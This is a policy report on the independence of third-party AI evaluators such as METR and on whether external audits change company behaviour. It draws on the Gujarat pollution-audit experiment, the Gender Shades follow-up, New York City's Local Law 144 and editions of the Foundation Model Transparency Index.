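A single fee is a fairly weak threat to an auditor's independence, because the auditor usually gets it whatever the report concludes. The hope of repeat work matters more. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, the report would cost the firm 0.4 × 5 × $200,000, or $400,000, on average. If a soft report had a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm $2 million, the soft report would cost only $100,000 on average. Honesty costs the firm less only if the chance of exposure exceeds 20%. This calculation leaves out the auditor's conscience, but it seems unwise to design a system that relies on conscience.

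An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on the company. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its unpaid assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Anthropic therefore had some influence over both the evidence and the wording.

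Evaluators differ in what funding they accept. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. According to *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was once open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

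Transluce still takes donations from employees of AI companies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all without conditions. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so the larger worry may be that it has a reason to be hard on OpenAI, which competes with its main donors' employer. As of November 2026, Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations.

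Apollo Research usually charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive a fair market price, as in established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it doesn't accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules cover payment for a single evaluation, but Apollo could still have an incentive to please a company in the hope of being hired again.

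### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

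The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which the plant couldn't influence.
3. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

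The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. The researchers also had independent measurements for these plants, so they could tell how often the auditors misreported. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from the regulator.

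Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. It does show that some milder safeguards were not enough, because Gujarat's old system already required auditors to be certified and barred plants from using the same auditor for more than three years in a row.

### What carries over to AI

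The finding about auditors who worked under both systems suggests that ordinary professionals report what their incentives favour. This probably applies widely, and there is no obvious reason why AI auditors would be an exception.

Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a pool of auditors who could each do the job. Anthropic and OpenAI have named only six organisations between them as embedded evaluators, and these aren't interchangeable. SecureBio's expertise is in biological risks and Goodfire's is in the internal workings of models, so it would make little sense to choose between them at random.

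A more basic problem with back-checks is that, as Cotra argues, there is no agreed measure of the risk of losing control of AI, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney can compare their readings with a legal limit. A model may do well on a benchmark only because it was trained to do well on that benchmark. Two teams may therefore disagree about the risk even if both are honest.

A second team can recheck other parts of an AI audit, much as it could remeasure a chimney's emissions. It can check whether a developer ran its hacking test before the release, or repeat the test and compare scores. Illinois mostly requires audits of this kind, so Gujarat's design would suit them better than METR's broad judgements about catastrophic risk.

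The fall in emissions is the Gujarat result least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat's plants couldn't refuse an audit, and the results went to a regulator that could shut plants down. Frontier AI developers can still end most outside evaluations, and the Illinois attorney general will receive only a redacted report.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Independence has become a practical question now that METR's staff have arrived at Anthropic. Some critics object to auditors working so closely with the company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician and AI auditor, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

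Gyges argues that METR was never independent in the first place, and makes five main points:

- METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.
- The free model access that METR accepts is worth millions of dollars.
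- Some of METR's philanthropic funding leads back to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had paid for that programme.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

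These points differ in strength. METR disclosed the social ties, so nobody disputes them. The funding argument is weaker, because Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always intended the RAND money for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. METR's staff size limits what it can examine, but hiring more people would not make it more independent. Anthropic's freedom to choose another evaluator seems the most serious problem, because stricter rules about money or friendships would not change it.

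Gyges is harshest about Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, calling it a lie meant to sabotage regulation. The essay offers no evidence of that intention, though the comparison was certainly too generous. METR described its role more modestly in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, saying it had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight". Gyges thinks METR should also have corrected Amodei.

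The counterargument is that an evaluator who keeps a safe distance won't learn enough. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Chiodo partly agrees. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But an auditor who spends months questioning the same engineers will get to know them, so the access Chiodo wants carries some of the risk he describes.

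METR's published criticisms are some evidence against capture. In May it faulted a risk report, and after its staff had begun working inside Anthropic, it suggested that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer who only wanted to please would not have made these criticisms. But redactions stop readers from checking METR's more reassuring conclusions, and outsiders cannot see any criticisms it decided not to make.

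A second team with no ties to either organisation could help by examining the same confidential evidence and writing its conclusions before reading METR's. A large difference between the two sets of conclusions wouldn't prove that METR was biased, for the reason Cotra gives. But if unconnected teams were regularly harsher than METR, the charge of capture would become much more convincing.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include owning no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it. Besides METR and SecureBio, Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients adopt Claude, so it could have an interest in Claude's sales even if it owns no shares in Anthropic.

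### Job offers and rivals' money

Evaluators have begun to write conflict-of-interest rules, but critics have found gaps in them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month or is about to join it can truthfully answer no.

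According to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures, one member of the team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was in talks with the company about a job. METR accurately answered no to the checklist question. Another METR researcher, who had recently left OpenAI, worked on the report that covered OpenAI and three other companies, but its checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

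A salary at a frontier developer could easily be worth more to an individual auditor than any fee is to the auditor's organisation, and only the individual knows how much they want the job.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a company's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but if Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake and would not bar the work. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Experts with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

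### Political pressure on government testers

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but its independence depends on the government of the day. The US testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official mentioned problems with coordination.

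An Associated Press investigation in November, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The information came from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

The centre was already weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

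Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The AP didn't report that anyone had changed a finding, but outsiders would have trouble noticing a change as long as the centre publishes nothing. So the halt in publication seems more worrying than the new reporting line, because coordination between a testing agency and the White House can be harmless when the agency's results are public.

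Pressure of this kind also weakens the case for having a regulator choose or pay auditors. An administration that wanted AI companies to look safe could assign them lenient auditors, and one that was feuding with a particular company could assign it harsh ones.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Dependence on the auditee's money | The company's control over access |
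| Assignment by a regulator | The company's power to choose a lenient auditor | Political pressure; the shortage of auditors |
| Rotation | Friendships and long-term contracts | The loss of what the last auditor learned |
| Cooling-off periods | The pull of a job at the auditee | A smaller pool of experts |
| Accreditation | Incompetence and obvious conflicts | A qualified auditor's wish to please a client |
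| Publication rights | Pressure to bury a finding | Redaction and self-censorship |

Pooled fees would be cheap. If each of the six companies in the White House accord paid $2 million a year into a fund, the $12 million total would exceed the US testing centre's budget. Brundage and colleagues would bar companies from paying their auditors directly, but only at the top two levels of assurance. Gujarat's auditors misreported even simple measurements, so the problem also affects easier audits. American accounting partly pools its fees. Listed companies pay their own auditors, but they also pay a levy for a public board that inspects the auditors' work. AI developers could fund back-checks in the same way before anyone agrees on who should pay for the main audit.

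Assigning auditors does more than pooling to remove the hope of repeat work, because a company can't rehire an auditor as a reward for a favorable report. Because there are so few auditors, a regulator could let the developer reject one candidate for a stated conflict of interest and then choose randomly from the rest. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment after the experiment.

Rotating auditors loses knowledge built up in earlier AI audits, which may not be a problem when auditors inspect chimneys. METR's May review used non-public information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier one, and a new auditor would have had to start again. A company can also use rotation as an excuse to drop a critic, as X did when it replaced FTI with BDO. A fixed term that neither side can shorten would prevent that. In American accounting, the lead partner on an audit must change every five years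 but the firm can stay, which preserves more of the knowledge.

Cooling-off periods are meant to limit conflicts of interest when people move between an auditor and a company it audits. In the United States, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company for a year after someone from its audit team becomes the company's chief executive or finance chief. California's auditor registry will impose a 12-month wait on people moving in the other direction. Long bans would make audits harder to staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and many such experts have worked at a frontier developer. A sensible minimum would be for auditors to disclose any job or consultancy from the past few years, and to remove anyone from an assessment as soon as they start discussing a job with the company being audited.

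The assurance industry is the strongest supporter of accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule favouring them, but the gap is real. Desai gives the example of a firm that tests safety controls it helped the developer design, which the accord doesn't forbid.

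In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued the country's AI assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, but found that independent firms were a relatively small part of it. The department considered accrediting firms, certifying their methods and certifying individual professionals. It preferred to start with individuals because the standards for judging firms and methods were still immature, and it planned for a group of experts to draft a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, has since left office, so the plan may change.

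Starting by accrediting individual auditors is reasonable for a young profession, and a code of ethics gives an honest auditor something to cite when a client applies pressure. But certified auditors in Gujarat misreported on a large scale. Accreditation is likely to help most when the accrediting body rechecks some audits and withdraws accreditation from auditors who got them badly wrong.

Publication rights matter most for evaluators like METR, who depend on the company for access rather than money. Amodei has promised that Anthropic won't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact gives up too much. Chiodo's position would be hard to defend for details that help people build weapons. A better answer is to let someone other than the company,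 such as a regulator who can read the full text, settle disputes over redactions.

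## Does outside scrutiny change what companies disclose and do?

Even an accurate audit by an independent, competent auditor may not change what a company discloses or does. Companies improve their products for their own reasons, so an improvement after an audit is weak evidence that the audit caused it. A convincing study would measure the product before and after the audit, compare it with similar unaudited products, and use a test the companies couldn't prepare for.

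Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot gets 20% of voting questions wrong, and a year later the figure is 12%. If an unaudited rival's chatbot went from 20% to 15% that year, general progress probably explains five of the eight points, leaving three for the audit. The audit's effect could be larger, because the rival may have read about it and fixed its own chatbot too. It could also be smaller. Auditors tend to publicise the worst results they find, and these are often partly bad luck, so a second test would probably look better even if the company did nothing. And if the second test repeats the original questions, the company may have corrected only those answers.

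A comparison group matters less when there is a record of why the company acted. For example, METR's questions about training led Anthropic to revise its 2025 risk report. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which independent researchers and Twitter's own staff both found that the company's image-cropping software favoured white faces. Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the software for most image previews. Users could see that the cropping had gone, though it's hard to say what the in-house study would have achieved without the outside one.

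### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known attempt to measure an audit's effect concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that about 80% of the people in one standard set of test photographs had lighter skin, as did 86% in another. A product could therefore do badly on darker faces and still score well.

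They built a more balanced test, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. About 45% of the people in it were women and 46% had darker skin. In May 2017 they used it to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They sent the companies the results that December with company names removed, and published them with the names in February 2018.

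*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes an August 2018 repeat of the test that added Amazon and Kairos. The "gap" in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups. The highest was always for women with darker skin.

| Product | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (percentage points) | Gap, 2018 (percentage points) |
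|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The study has no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could have started even worse and improved just as fast as the others.

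That is hard to believe for Amazon. IBM's gap shrank the least of the three, by 17.7 points. To have improved by even that much, Amazon would have had to start with a gap of about 49 points, which means misclassifying roughly half of all darker-skinned women, no better than chance. Kairos would have needed a starting gap of about 40 points, which is bad but possible, so the comparison with Kairos is less informative.

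Kairos was also an imperfect comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to the original audit, which was partly why Raji and Buolamwini chose it. If Kairos had already begun to fix its software, the comparison understates what the audit achieved.

The timing also suggests that the audit mattered. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, though that is so soon that it may already have been working on one. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months and released theirs a day apart. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The audit probably caused much of the improvement, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate reliably how much.

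The test was fairly hard to game because the researchers had not given any company the photographs before repeating it. However, the original paper contained enough detail for IBM to build a similar set. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas the follow-up audit found 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. If the researchers had relied on IBM's figures, they would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

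Outside audits may only give companies a reason to fix what the auditors test. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several face-analysis tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

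A company's response to an audit can also do harm. To make its software fairer, IBM assembled a large collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. More accurate face recognition also isn't obviously better for people who don't want the police to use it on them. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, while Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. Campaigners had been citing the audit for two years, which may have helped, but nobody can say how much because the companies acted during nationwide protests over racial justice.

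### New York City's compulsory audits

Gender Shades worked through publicity, which can't cover every product. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits for a whole category of products, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023.

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The summary gives impact ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two. Legislators hoped applicants would use this information to avoid biased tools, and employers would then look for fairer ones.

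The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

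Even an employer that accepts the duty has some choice over which data the audit uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the audit can leave out some past data, such as particular time periods, as long as the employer discloses this. The audit can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so readers may learn little about the employer that posts the result.

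### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for the audits in autumn 2023. The researchers trained 155 students to look through employers' websites as a determined job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

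The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer could have no visible audit for several reasons. It might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was outside the law. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, put the audit where the students couldn't find it, or had an audit done and kept the result private. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which applies. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

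The sample was also unusual because it consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates. Tools for screening warehouse or restaurant workers may be more common or work differently.

There is some evidence that employers hid bad results. Auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post them. Withholding an audit can make financial sense. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single violation can cost at most about $550,000 a year, and only if the city detects it. A published impact ratio below 0.8, which fails the four-fifths rule, could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

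Of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found, only nine were below 0.8. The published audits are probably not typical, because auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in the city. Whether applicants gained depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters' decisions.

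### Audits that reassure too much

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and examined all 116 audits they found up to November 2024. About half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which shows that some employers published unflattering results. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine in 386, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

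More worryingly, auditors calculate the ratios without the many applicants who don't state their race or sex. For this reason, 83% of the audits excluded at least some applicants, and several excluded far more than they included.

A made-up example shows how much missing data on applicants' sex can matter. A tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 27 of 100 women, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 27 of 150 women, or 18%, and the ratio is 0.60. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio is 1.71. The published figure is less precise than it looks, because the data are compatible with ratios from 0.60 to 1.71.

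Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this is unrealistic because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, that share fell to 28%, which is still a lot of doubt for a document meant to inform job applicants.

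Some audits could not detect bias. When an employer has too little real data, the law lets the auditor use test data instead, and 16% of the audit reports did. In some of these cases, the auditor used a computer program to generate applicants' scores at random. Random scores average about the same for men and women, whatever the real tool does.

Readers who see only an audit's conclusion could easily be misled. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. A vendor advertised that its audit had made sure its screening features were free from "any biases". An employer that believes such a statement may look less carefully for discrimination than one that has had no audit. A weak audit could plausibly do harm in this way,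 though Gerchick and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. They have published their data and code, so a sceptic can check the calculations.

### Weak enforcement, and what changed in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's reviews. 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city went to the wrong place.

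*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives more figures from the Comptroller's report. The agency received two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. If these figures are right, the low number of complaints is little evidence of how well employers behaved. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and those who wanted to complain had trouble reaching the right office.

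The agency promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper and the blog's author expect tougher enforcement in 2026. All three sell services to employers who worry about the law, and DCI produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. Fines would be better evidence of tougher enforcement than their predictions.

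New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could provide some of the missing evidence about outcomes, but its title mentions only employees, and it may leave out people the tools rejected. For now, the evidence fits the Center for Democracy & Technology's view that the hiring law is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It doesn't show that compulsory audits are bound to fail, because the city never seriously tried to enforce that law.

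### Three editions of a transparency index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) offers a different test because it measures what AI companies disclose and also aims to encourage them to share more. The researchers score 100 items, which they call "indicators".

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
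| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The rise in scores in 2024 is good evidence that asking companies for information can work. All eight companies from the first edition improved on the same indicators, by 19 points on average. Some of the rise may be due to a change in method, because the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023 and may have missed some, then asked each company to submit a report for the next edition. But *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average company disclosed new information about 16.6 indicators. The companies disclosed it in reports that the researchers had requested, so its cause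 is unusually clear. Some of the new information revealed little, as when companies clarified that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

Being asked for a report seems to have mattered more to companies than having received a low score in 2023. The six companies that joined in 2024 averaged 57.5, almost the same as the 58 averaged by the eight that already had a public score. However, the newcomers had volunteered and could read the indicators in advance. Five of the 19 companies the researchers approached didn't submit a report, so the newcomers may have been more open than most.

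The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret, and the headline drop of 17 points exaggerates it. The nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49 on average. Most of the remaining drop came from changes in which companies took part. The four companies added that year averaged less than 22, and some of the highest scorers of 2024 were no longer included.

Even the six-point average fall among the nine returning companies reflects both less disclosure and harder questions. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in vague terms such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the specific abilities it had trained the model for. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so little can be compared directly. The average also hides large differences between companies. IBM and Writer improved considerably, while Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost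 29.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies approached in 2024 submitted a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in an excellent one. If so, a ranking can lead the worst performers to improve a little without giving any company a reason to aim for the top.

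The score also partly reflects how much effort a company puts into responding to the researchers. In 2025 the researchers showed each company its provisional marks and invited a response, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher on average. Some of the responses will have added useful information to the public record. But a company that assigns someone to argue with the researchers will probably score higher than an equally open one that doesn't.

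Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to establish why a company changed its practices. They point to a promising method that Kogen used in 2022 to study an index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Similar interviews could show whether AI companies stopped cooperating with the Foundation Model Transparency Index because they had something to hide or because they no longer cared about the ranking. The December 2025 edition of that index appears to be the latest, so there are no newer scores to show whether the decline has continued.

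### Comparing the cases

The table ranks these cases and several from earlier sections roughly by how well the evidence connects the scrutiny to the change. Famous successes are probably overrepresented, because researchers have less reason to follow up on an audit that everyone ignored.

| Case | Type of scrutiny | Change observed | Strength of the causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Compulsory audits with random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks | More truthful reports and lower emissions | Strong, from a randomised experiment, but not about AI |
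| Transparency index, 2024 | Public scores and a request for information | New information on 16.6 indicators per company | Fairly strong for the disclosures; weak for any lasting effect |
| Gender Shades | Uninvited audit that named three companies | Much smaller error gaps at all three | Moderate, because the comparison companies have no earlier results |
| Twitter's image cropping | Outside and in-house tests | Twitter dropped the software for most previews | Moderate, because Twitter acknowledged the bias but its own staff had also found it |
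| AlgorithmWatch's election tests | Uninvited test, with results sent to three companies | Microsoft's chatbot changed within three weeks; Google's and OpenAI's didn't | Weak to moderate, with one company changing and a short wait |
| Counts of Grok's images | Uninvited counts and campaigning | X restricted image creation | Weak, because governments and victims were also applying pressure |
| EU platform audits | Compulsory yearly audits that platforms pay for | Negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% | Weak, because better paperwork and a change of auditor may explain part of it |
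| Local Law 144 | Compulsory yearly audits that employers pay for | Few published audits; some employers gave up the tools | Weak, with no measure of bias from before the law |
| Transparency index, 2025 | Public scores on mostly new indicators | Average score fell by 17 points | Very weak, because the companies and the questions both changed |
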